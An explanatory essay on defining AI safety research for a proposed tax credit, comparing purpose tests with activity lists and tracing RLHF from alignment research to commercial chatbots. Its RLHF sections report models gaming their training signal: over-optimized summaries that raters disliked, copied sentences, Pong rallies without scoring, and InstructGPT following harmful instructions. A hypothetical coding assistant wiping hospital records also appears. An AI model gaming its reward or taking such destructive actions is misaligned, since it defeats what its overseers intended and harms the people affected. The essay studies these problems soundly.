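# Defining AI safety work for a tax credit: by its purpose or by a list of activities

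## What a safety tax credit has to define

A proposed tax credit for AI safety research would let a company subtract part of its spending on that research from the tax it owes. Safety research aims to lower the chance or severity of harm from AI systems. AI companies do it alongside capabilities research, which aims to make those systems do more, or work better or more cheaply. A government that wants to subsidize safety research and leave capabilities research to the market needs a legal definition that separates the two.

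Lawmakers can define AI safety work in two main ways. Under a purpose test, work qualifies if it aims to reduce risk from AI. Under an activity list, work qualifies if it is a listed type, such as interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. The choice matters most for techniques that serve both safety and sales. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It began as research into alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make a system do what its designers or users intend, and companies later adopted it to help train commercial chatbots.

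### How a research tax credit works

A tax credit is worth more than a deduction of the same size. A deduction lowers a company's taxable income, so at the US corporate rate of 21%, a $100 deduction saves $21. A $100 credit takes $100 off the tax bill. A 25% credit therefore saves a company $25 for every $100 of qualifying spending, if the company owes enough tax to use the credit.

The United States has had a general research tax credit since 1981. Companies claim it on researchers' wages, supplies and part of what they pay outside contractors; equipment and buildings generally do not count. They choose between two formulas, both of which Congress designed to reward only research beyond a company's usual level. The more popular formula pays 14% of a company's qualifying research spending above half its average for the previous three years.

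Under that formula, spending more on research now reduces a company's later credits. An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents this year, but it also raises the three-year average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. That raises the threshold by a sixth of a dollar and reduces the credit by about 2.3 cents in each of those years. The company therefore loses about half of the 14 cents, or slightly less after allowing for the delay. The Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, puts the remaining subsidy at about 8% in *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), and the average across both formulas at 8.2%. It concludes that the elaborate design is no better than a flat credit at reaching new research.

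They also estimate that the credit raises research investment by between 8.6% and 34.3%, depending on how strongly companies respond to cost. Even at the top of that range, about three quarters of the research that earns the credit would have gone ahead without it. A safety credit would achieve nothing unless it led companies to spend more on safety than they otherwise would.

### Why governments might pay for safety research

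Economists justify research subsidies by spillovers, the benefits that reach people other than the company that paid for the research. A company decides how much research to do based on its own return, so it does too little when others get much of the benefit. In most of the estimates that the Congressional Research Service reviewed, society's return on research was two to four times the company's, and in one it was twenty times. Spillovers can also be negative, as when rivals racing towards the same discovery together spend more than it is worth to society. Economists have found that, for research in general, the benefits outweigh this waste.

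The main spillover from AI safety work is harm that other people avoid. In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI laboratories keep the rewards of powerful systems while the gravest risks, such as malicious use and loss of human control, fall on society. They estimate that laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times as much in making systems powerful as in making them safe. They favor a tax credit because it can make safety research profitable without making capabilities research unprofitable, which suits a government that sees AI as a race with China. But their ratio depends on what counts as safety work. A company that counted all its RLHF training as safety work would report a much smaller gap.

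*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that proposes a 25% credit, gives an example of the pressure on safety budgets. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on the safety of very advanced AI. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, and both leaders resigned. One of them wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. This fits Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's account, though one case cannot establish that the whole industry spends too little.

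Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety work, since a chatbot that insults customers or gives dangerous instructions loses business. The case for a subsidy is therefore strongest for work whose benefits the company cannot sell. The Congressional Research Service calculated that a research credit should be 14% if society's return is twice the company's, 21% if it is four times, and 26.6% if it is twenty times. On that scale, an effective rate of 25% suits research worth far more to the public than to the company that does it. It is hard to measure whether safety research is worth that much more to the public, because much of its value depends on the probability of disasters that have not happened.

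The general research credit does little to favour safety work, because companies choose projects by private return and earn the credit on whatever qualifies as research. A safety credit would steer money towards safety work only because its definition is narrower. If that definition covered most AI development, the credit would become a second general research credit.

### Two rules and two errors

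An illustrative purpose test, not taken from any bill, could read:

> A taxpayer may claim the credit for research it undertakes primarily to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm from artificial intelligence systems.

An equally illustrative activity list could read:

> A taxpayer may claim the credit for (a) research into how a model's internal computations produce its outputs; (b) searches for inputs that make a model fail or misbehave; and (c) any other activity that the Secretary of the Treasury names by regulation.

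The two clauses part company over quite ordinary projects. Suppose that a company studies the mistakes people make when they rate a model's answers, because it fears that a model trained on those ratings will learn to exploit the mistakes. The study passes the purpose test, but it earns nothing under the list until the Secretary adds it. Now suppose that a company examines a model's internal computations solely to find parts it can remove, so that the model runs more cheaply. That work falls squarely under item (a) of the list and fails the purpose test. (Lawmakers could also pay for measured results, whatever the aim or kind of work, which would be an effect test.)

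Under any of these definitions, a government can mistakenly pay for work that is not safety work or that the company would have done anyway, or mistakenly refuse to pay for work that lowers risk. The first error shows up in the public accounts, at least in total, but the second is harder to notice because there is no record of research that a company never started.

A company can be overpaid if it relabels existing spending to earn the credit without changing its work. But overpayment can also happen without bad faith. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, observes that outsiders can detect and count computing power, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capabilities research is harder, and genuine safety research can also advance capabilities, an effect called a capability spillover.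 In Gan's economic model of an AI laboratory, a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed division of computing power before it knows how well safety research works, unless there are capability spillovers. This result depends on the scenario Gan assumed, but it suggests that the overlap is a practical difficulty for regulators as well as a problem of vocabulary.

Neither sample clause deals with work that a company would have done anyway. A company's tests for dangerous failures can have a safety purpose and appear on every list of activities, even if the company had planned to run them without a subsidy. Governments usually handle this with a baseline, as ARI did by limiting its credit to spending above the previous year's. The record of the American research credit suggests that baselines can fail. A definition can help indirectly by excluding work that companies already have strong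 commercial reasons to do, although some of that work also lowers risk.

The same question of definition arises wherever governments try to steer companies towards safety work. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended using incentives to move resources into safety research, among other uses, if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. They concede in a footnote that one possible condition, allowing reinforcement learning (training by reward) only for alignment, "may be impossible to verify in principle".

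### Rules and standards

Legal theorists treat this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a judge or official decides the content of a standard afterwards, case by case. Rules typically take more work to create, but standards tend to take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the official who judges what they did.

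An activity list is a rule in this sense and a purpose test is a standard. Before publishing the sample list, Treasury staff would have to learn what research into a model's internal computations involves and decide where it stops, then revisit the question as the field changed. The purpose test takes one sentence to write, but a company must later document its reasons for each project, and a tax examiner must decide whether to believe them. The examiner may know little about machine learning and will know far less about the company's reasons than the company does.

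Writing a list of qualifying activities takes work up front, which is easier to justify the more often people use the law. That usually favours rules in taxation, where millions of people may apply the same provision. The case for a list is weaker here because few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and the techniques change so quickly that the government would have to keep rewriting it. However, each of those companies runs a great many projects, and a purpose test requires a judgement about every one.

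Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to them than to follow a standard whose content is settled later. A credit changes research only if managers count on it when they set budgets. If they see an even chance that an examiner will accept a project, a 25% credit is worth about 12.5% to them when they decide, and some projects that the full credit would have supported will not start. The American research credit already suffers from this kind of uncertainty. Critics cited in an earlier report by the Congressional Research Service (2016) said that disputes with the tax authorities weakened its effect and that it did too little to target research with high returns to society. Clearer categories would reduce the disputes but could make the targeting worse if lawmakers chose them badly.

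Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) restates the distinction between how detailed a law is and when its content is decided. If the tax authority published thirty pages of guidance on what counts as a safety purpose, much of the purpose test would work as a rule. If a list of activities included "interpretability" without defining it, examiners would have to decide afterwards what it meant, much as they do under a standard.

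### An invented developer

The table shows a hypothetical developer's yearly spending, in millions of dollars, with and without a 25% credit. The developer sells a chatbot, which it calls its assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Budget line | With the credit | Without the credit | Additional spending | Credit at 25%, if the line qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF training of its commercial assistant | 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
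| Research into where human raters fail | 20 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 15 | 10 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Adversarial testing | 15 | 15 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Total | 150 | 137 | 13 | 37.5 |

Adversarial testing means searching for inputs that make a model fail or misbehave. The developer would do all of it without a subsidy, because it will not release an untested product. It would also do all of the RLHF training, because customers will not pay for an assistant that ignores their instructions. The credit changes the developer's plans only for interpretability and the research into human raters, where the commercial return is less certain.

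If all four lines qualify, the government gives up $37.5 million in tax. If only the rater research and interpretability qualify, it gives up $8.75 million. Safety spending rises by $13 million in both cases, so the government pays about $2.88 for each additional dollar under the wide definition and about 67 cents under the narrow one. The RLHF line alone accounts for $25 million of the difference, so whether it qualifies affects the government's cost more than everything else in the table.

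These figures are based on the assumption that companies respond strongly to the credit. A 25% credit cuts the cost of research by about a quarter, and the developer then spends two thirds more on rater research and 50% more on interpretability. That means each 1% fall in cost raises its spending by roughly 2.7% on rater research and 2% on interpretability. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, recent studies of research in general found increases of between 2% and 4% for each 1% fall in cost, while older ones found about 1%. At the older figure, the developer would add only about $5.5 million, and both definitions would look like worse value.

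A definition can also be too narrow. The sample activity list covers interpretability and adversarial testing but leaves out the study of human raters, so the developer cuts its rater research back to $12 million. The credit then costs the government $7.5 million, which is $1.25 million less than the $8.75 million above, but additional spending on safety research falls by $8 million, from $13 million to $5 million.

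## Two American proposals and where they draw the line

The hypothetical developer cut its rater research because the sample list did not cover it. ARI guarded against such gaps by making its own list very broad. In its March 2025 memo, it named eight areas of AI security and responsible development, and a company could claim the 25% credit for research in any of them. Haykel calls the approach expansive in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a later post on ARI's website. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also start with broad categories but rely more on audits and on taking the money back after a failure.

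### ARI's eight areas

ARI gives each area one line of definition. Some of the lines describe a kind of work and others describe an aim.

| Area in the memo | Research that would qualify | What an examiner would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management practices | Mostly the kind of work |
| AI Security | Protections against adversarial attacks and unauthorized access | The aim |
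| AI Safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | The kind of work |
| Bias and Fairness | Ways to identify and reduce discriminatory outcomes | The aim |
| AI Alignment | Ways to make AI systems align with human values | The aim |
| Transparency | Interpretability and explainability | The kind of work |
| Data Privacy | Privacy-preserving methods | Both |
| Human-AI Collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | The kind of work |

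Transparency is the clearest example of a listed activity. Interpretability research has recognizable methods, and an examiner with technical help could usually tell from a project plan whether a team was doing it. The company's reasons would not matter, so even a study done only to cut running costs would qualify for the credit.

ARI's phrase for alignment work, however, "approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values", does not specify a method. One team might change how it trains a model and another might study how people disagree about values, and an examiner would have to ask what each team was trying to achieve. A company claiming the credit under this heading therefore faces a purpose test, even though the heading appears in a list. The same is true of security and fairness, although their aims are narrower and easier to check.

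Human-AI Collaboration is probably the loosest of the eight areas, since its definition does not mention risk. A team that redesigned a chat window so that office workers finished their tasks sooner could file a claim. An examiner might refuse it because the credit as a whole is for security and responsible development, but ARI does not say whether a project must fit that general description as well as one of the eight areas. Such a requirement would add a purpose test to every claim. Without it, the credit would pay for a good deal of ordinary product design.

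ARI's proposed credit would also be 25% in every area. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that governments should match each tax measure to a specific harm, because the harms from AI differ. A single rate for everything from data privacy to fail-safe mechanisms would instead give as much support to work that companies already do to satisfy customers as to work that no customer would pay for.

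Haykel's post changes the substance of one area. "Bias and Fairness" becomes "Fairness", and the definition now covers methods for ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits. A developer that improved its chatbot's Spanish until it matched the English would qualify more easily under the new wording, although the work would also win it Spanish-speaking customers. A study that found discrimination in a hiring tool without fixing it would fit the old wording better. ARI gives no reason for the change, but it was lobbying Republicans at the time and may have wanted language they would accept.

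None of the eight definitions deals with types of cost, the most important of which for AI research is computing power. Arbel (2026) writes in *Catalytic Regulation* that OpenAI left its safety team with only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power instead of the promised fifth. ARI does not say whether computing counts as a qualifying investment. According to Compute Law Blog, rented cloud computing can count under the general research credit, but a company's own equipment generally does not. If a safety credit followed the same rules, two developers could run the same experiment and receive different amounts because one rents its chips and the other owns them.

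These rules also become outdated. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernize a computer-related rule in the general credit. A columnist agreed in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) that the existing regulations may exclude an entire class of technology research.

### ARI's conditions

To earn the credit, a company must do research in one of the eight areas, spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses the dangers of its models and what it does about them. The memo calls this document a Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's name for its own framework, while Haykel uses OpenAI's name, Preparedness Framework. Unlike the memo, Haykel also asks for if-then statements that commit a developer to particular actions once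 a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

The framework condition applies to the whole company, so it cannot separate safety research from product design. A developer with an excellent framework could still claim the credit for designing its chat window.

The publication requirement does more to separate safety research from capabilities research. Companies tend to keep commercially valuable methods to themselves, and many would rather forgo a credit worth a quarter of a project's cost than share the results with rivals. They would therefore not claim the credit for some capabilities research, and no examiner would need to classify it. Haykel adds that outsiders could read the published work and judge whether the credit was promoting meaningful research. But ARI would let companies redact findings for security and would leave the publication standards to the agencies, so a company might publish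 a thin report and keep the useful details to itself. A company might also choose not to claim the credit for real safety research that gives it a commercial advantage.

The spending condition depends heavily on the definition, because a company has to classify two years of research to show that its spending rose. For a listed activity, it can check old project plans. For an area defined by aim, it has to reconstruct why it started last year's projects, when nobody had a tax reason to record that. It could also apply the definition strictly to the earlier projects and generously to the later ones. Suppose a developer spends $30 million a year on designing its assistant's interface. If it leaves that spending out of last year's total and counts it this year under Human-AI Collaboration, its safety spending appears to rise by $30 million even though nobody's work has changed.

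ARI leaves the details to the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. They could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. The eight areas are therefore broad categories rather than finished rules, and the Treasury could turn "alignment" into a list of named methods. Haykel mentions no end date for the credit, but ARI's memo proposes ending it after ten years, partly so that Congress reviews it in light of new technology. Ten years is a long time in this field, so the agencies would have to do most of the updating.

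### What the credit would be worth

Haykel illustrates the credit with a fictional developer called Matrix, which earned $1 billion before tax in 2024 and made $40 million of qualifying investments. He puts Matrix's benefit at $10 million, a quarter of those investments.

ARI's spending condition could mean that only the increase over the previous year earns the credit. Haykel instead applies the 25% to the whole $40 million, provided the company spends more than it did the previous year. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, a $1 million increase would earn it a $10 million credit. If it had spent $40.5 million, it would get nothing. This gives a company in Matrix's position good reason to raise its safety budget every year, but little reason to raise it by more than a trivial amount.

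Paying only for the increase would cost far less, at $250,000 in the $39 million case. But the effect that halves the general research credit would then remove nearly all the incentive for a company whose safety spending rises every year anyway. An extra dollar earns the company 25 cents this year and costs it 25 cents the next, so it gains only the use of that money for a year, worth about one cent at 5% interest. Neither reading of the condition does well at paying only for additional spending, so that depends more on the definition of qualifying research.

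Haykel's example is also ambiguous about whether the tax break is a credit or a deduction. He describes the $10 million as income on which Matrix would not pay tax, which would make it a deduction. At the 21% corporate rate, Matrix would then save only $2.1 million, or 5.25% of what it spent. ARI's memo describes a 25% credit and does not mention exempt income, so Haykel's wording may just be loose, but a bill would have to specify which one it means.

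*Tax incentives for AI safety*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, sketches something in between. A company could deduct an extra 50% of what it spends on measures such as alignment research, cybersecurity and oversight. Matrix would save $4.2 million. The post's author saw more problems than benefits in the idea.

The size of the benefit affects how much a loose definition matters. A developer that relabelled its $30 million interface team as safety work would gain $7.5 million under a true 25% credit but less than $1.6 million under the exemption, which might not justify a dispute with the IRS. Developers that make a loss would gain nothing from either, because they owe no tax. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable for them, so that the government pays it in cash, or letting them transfer or trade it.

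### Broad categories first

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel published their article in 2026, after circulating a draft in 2025 under the title *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, reviewed the draft, so his account of the qualifying research describes that version. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel wanted to tie the tax benefits to safety spending that officials could verify, and their examples were workforce training in secure AI design, alignment research, tests of robustness against attack, and interpretability.

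Most of these are kinds of work. Alignment research is the exception because it is defined by an aim, "to ensure systems behave as intended". Both proposals therefore apply a purpose test to alignment research but treat interpretability as an activity. Workforce training is an odd inclusion in a research credit because a course in secure design produces no new knowledge, though it may reduce risk by giving a company more people who can build secure systems.

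The demand for verifiable spending favours a list of activities. Payroll records and test logs can show that a company paid ten people to search for inputs that make its model fail, but not whether it did so out of concern for the public or because a large customer had complained.

According to Narotzki, the authors accept that nobody can yet measure safety investment precisely. AI developers lack the clear regulatory endpoints that drug companies have. But the authors argue that waiting for better measures would favour capabilities research, so the government should start with broad categories and refine them as the field matures. For instance, it might at first accept any search for a model's failures, and later only searches for failures that could cause serious harm.

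This order of events suits a young field. The hypothetical developer's rater research would have a good chance of qualifying early on as alignment research, whereas a narrow list written at the start might miss it. But the government would overpay in the first years, when it knows least. Narrowing the categories later could also be difficult, because companies would have built budgets around them. The draft predicted that companies would lobby for weaker standards and exploit loopholes, and they would presumably fight at least as hard to keep a credit.

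Arbel suggests that lawmakers could also adjust the amount of support, lowering it if AI capabilities stall and raising it if progress continues. That would limit the total cost of a poor definition, but the government would still pay for the wrong projects.

### Audits and repayment

Arbel considers the difficulty of telling safety investment from general capability development the most serious objection to the credit. He writes that he and Eyal-Cohen designed attestation (formally vouching that a claim is true) and audit mechanisms to address it, and that companies would gain little from gaming a modest subsidy. According to a summary on Arbel's website of the draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the IRS would draw on its experience of judging research claims, require detailed safety documentation and use benchmarks as the industry develops them.

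Documentation helps most with listed activities. For alignment research, it would include the company's own account of its aims, written with the credit in mind. A company could improve its scores on safety benchmarks, which look more objective, simply by building a more capable model. Arbel himself points to studies in which those scores rose with general capability. The draft also acknowledges that tax officials might need extensive retraining or outside help to judge such evidence.

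Eyal-Cohen and Arbel add a check that ARI does not have. Under their draft, a company would have to repay tax benefits if its AI systems later caused significant safety failures. It would also face tax surcharges for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure. The draft's abstract, available in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, lists escalating penalties as one of four mechanisms. The published article's abstract lists only three and drops penalties as a separate item, but it keeps the repayment rule and adds that the recovered money would fund public safety initiatives.

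Repayment is an unusual effect test because it depends on the company's products rather than the research that earned the credit. It gives companies a reason to prevent failures, but it does little to enforce the definition. Suppose a developer receives a $10 million credit for interpretability research, and two years later its coding assistant wipes a hospital's records. The developer would have to repay the credit even if the research was excellent and had nothing to do with the coding assistant. A competitor that had relabelled its interface team to claim the credit would keep the money if it had no accident.

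Managers also value the credit less when they might have to repay it, much as they do when they are unsure how an examiner will rule. A 25% credit with a one-in-five chance of full repayment is worth about 20%. The reduction would be largest for developers whose systems are most likely to cause serious failures, and the public most needs safety research from those developers.

The authors also propose a credit for customers who buy safe AI products, which requires no definition of safety research. Arbel gives the example of a 10% credit on each token, the unit of text by which AI companies bill. A business that spent $1 million on a certified model would get $100,000 back. Certification would require evidence of, among other things, robustness to hostile inputs and safeguards against misuse, and officials would update the criteria once or twice a year. The certifier, rather than the tax examiner,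 would then make the hard judgement about what qualifies. Arbel concedes that a comprehensive set of criteria may not exist yet.

### The record in Congress

In March 2025 Axios reported that ARI was about to press Republicans to include its credit in that year's reconciliation package, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Axios thought lawmakers would accept a financial incentive more readily than regulation, in which Republicans had almost no interest.

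The package became law in July 2025 without a credit for AI safety research. It did improve the tax treatment of research in general, and the Joint Economic Committee of Congress wrote that the law tilted after-tax returns towards research, investment and startups. Like the general research credit, these changes did not favour safety work over capabilities research.

Congress does not appear to have taken up the idea since, though lawmakers have introduced other tax bills on research or AI. A Senate bill of May 2025 proposed larger tax benefits for research of all kinds and had 17 Republican and 17 Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *American Innovation and Jobs Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would instead impose an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity".

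The proposal most similar to a safety credit is a House bill on staff training, the *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026). Companies could claim 30% of the cost of teaching employees to use, manage and build AI systems, up to $2,500 per employee each year. As FedScoop reported in *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*, the sponsors define eligible training largely through a list: accredited courses, certificate programs, workshops, and in-house teaching on subjects such as AI ethics and prompt engineering. A list suits training because a course has a syllabus and an invoice, so nobody needs to ask why the company bought it. The cap also limits the loss if a category proves too broad, since a company reaches it after spending about $8,300 on an employee in a year. ARI proposes no such cap, so a mistake in its definition would cost the government more when the developer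 is larger.

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a bill that would tie data centers' tax benefits to results, namely meeting efficiency and sustainability standards. Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July 2026. Officials can meter a building's electricity and water, but they have no comparable way to measure how much risk a piece of alignment research removes.

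In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found broad public demand for action on AI but no clear sign of what form it would take. Crowell & Moring expected the new majorities to press for legislation on data centers and the safety of the most advanced models, among other subjects, and noted that members of both parties support requiring the companies that build those models to have risk frameworks. If Congress made such frameworks compulsory, ARI's framework condition would add little to what the law already required of developers, and ARI's credit would depend even more on how the eight areas were defined.

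## How RLHF went from alignment research to commercial chatbots

RLHF fits ARI's description of alignment work, and the researchers who developed it gave safety as one of their reasons. But even researchers who worry about the same risks disagree over whether the work did more to make AI safe or to speed up its commercial growth.

### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it from the internet, a stage they call pretraining. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a question. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of asking the company's model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a web page with those words would continue.

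To turn such a model into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate answers that people have written. In RLHF, the next step, people compare two or more of the model's answers to the same prompt and pick the best, which they find easier than giving each answer a consistent score.

The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the following loss for each comparison:

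> loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Here x is the prompt, a is the answer the person preferred, b is the answer they rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that people will prefer a. If the reward model scores a at 2 and b at 1, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores a at 1 and b at 2, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all the comparisons. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

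The developers then train the language model itself by reinforcement learning. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full reward includes a penalty for drifting from the original model:

> R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and the model has become ten times as likely to give some answer, that answer loses 1.15 points. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The reward model was trained only on ordinary answers, so without the penalty the language model can drift towards strange text that happens to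 score well.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gave a formula for the best model that RLHF could reach, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). With β at 0.5, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of one answer over another by 7.4. In theory, RLHF only makes some of the original model's answers more common and others rarer. It therefore brings out existing abilities more than it adds new ones, though this distinction may not matter to a customer who could not get a useful answer before.

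### From simulated robots to Reddit posts

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the modern version of the method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that it is hard to write a reward function for a task such as cleaning a table, and that a system trained on a crude one may maximize the reward without doing what anyone wanted. They linked this difficulty to wider concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems. But they also had the practical aim of extending reinforcement learning, which had succeeded mostly at tasks with a well-specified reward, to the many tasks without one.

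In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better one. With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons, it matched or beat the ordinary method on some of the seven Atari games tested, but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, although it is unclear how to write a reward for that behaviour.

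Earlier researchers had trained systems on human preferences, but only for much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues made the approach cheap enough for harder ones, because people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. They estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. In an early sign of later trouble, when they collected all the human judgments at the start instead of throughout training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to rallies that could go on for ever.

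Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. They hoped to make reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". It took only 5,000 comparisons to train the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vivid style, and raters preferred the trained model to the original 86% of the time.

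Results were worse for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarizing news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts, so the model had learned what they rewarded but not quite what the researchers wanted. The researchers had told the raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy.

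Stiennon and colleagues dealt with much of this by working closely with their raters. They trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters then preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the RLHF models' advantage came from writing longer summaries.

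"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also measured the effect of training a model too hard against a reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people disliked. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their work was also partly motivated by long-term worries about AI systems that do not do what people want. They also listed possible harms, including models that manipulate people's beliefs and job losses from better automation. They therefore recognized a capability spillover two years before ChatGPT.

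### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI's alignment team next tried the method on requests from the company's customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argued that GPT-3 was misaligned in the sense that it was trained to predict web text rather than to follow a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The team called the retrained models InstructGPT.

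About 40 contractors wrote or ranked answers. The team used roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. For each prompt in the reward model's data, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for calculating the loss.

Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, and it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked it to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and it usually followed harmful instructions. When the prompt asked for toxic text, its answers were more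 toxic than GPT-3's, because the team had put helpfulness first during training.

RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax and reduced it by adding a term to the training objective:

> average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(ordinary text)

The extra term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. The team had a safety reason for wanting a low alignment tax, since developers might refuse to use a technique that made their models less capable. Protecting the model's capabilities was therefore part of the alignment research.

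Fine-tuning took far less computing than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day's work at a million billion operations a second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and RLHF took 60, or about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. The team concluded that, for its customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models, an argument that could also be made for purely commercial reasons.

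The researchers tried to separate their work from ordinary product development. They wrote in a footnote that companies often fine-tune models on human data to get good performance on their own use case, whereas this project aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. That distinction amounts to a purpose test, which the research passed by their own account.

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They reported that RLHF improved their models' results on almost all language tests, largely replacing the alignment tax with a performance gain, and did not interfere with training for skills such as programming. They updated their models about once a week with fresh feedback.

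### From an alignment team to a product

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early research on RLHF, described in early 2023 how it reached OpenAI's customers. He had first written about the idea in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017, where his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback instead of a simulation. A first attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2017, then built a larger team that completed the GPT-2 experiments in 2019.

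When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined its summarization work until the method seemed ready for production. Some members began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike replaced him. On this account, the same people moved the method from safety research into products step by step, without anyone making a single decision to do so.

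OpenAI tested InstructGPT with selected customers in 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT the default for software developers who pay to use its models. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described it as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

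But according to OpenAI's later index of its models, it trained the main InstructGPT models it sold for most of 2022 by imitation, without reinforcement learning. These models learned from answers that people had written and from the model's own answers that raters had given top marks. The index lists only text-davinci-003, from November 2022, as trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

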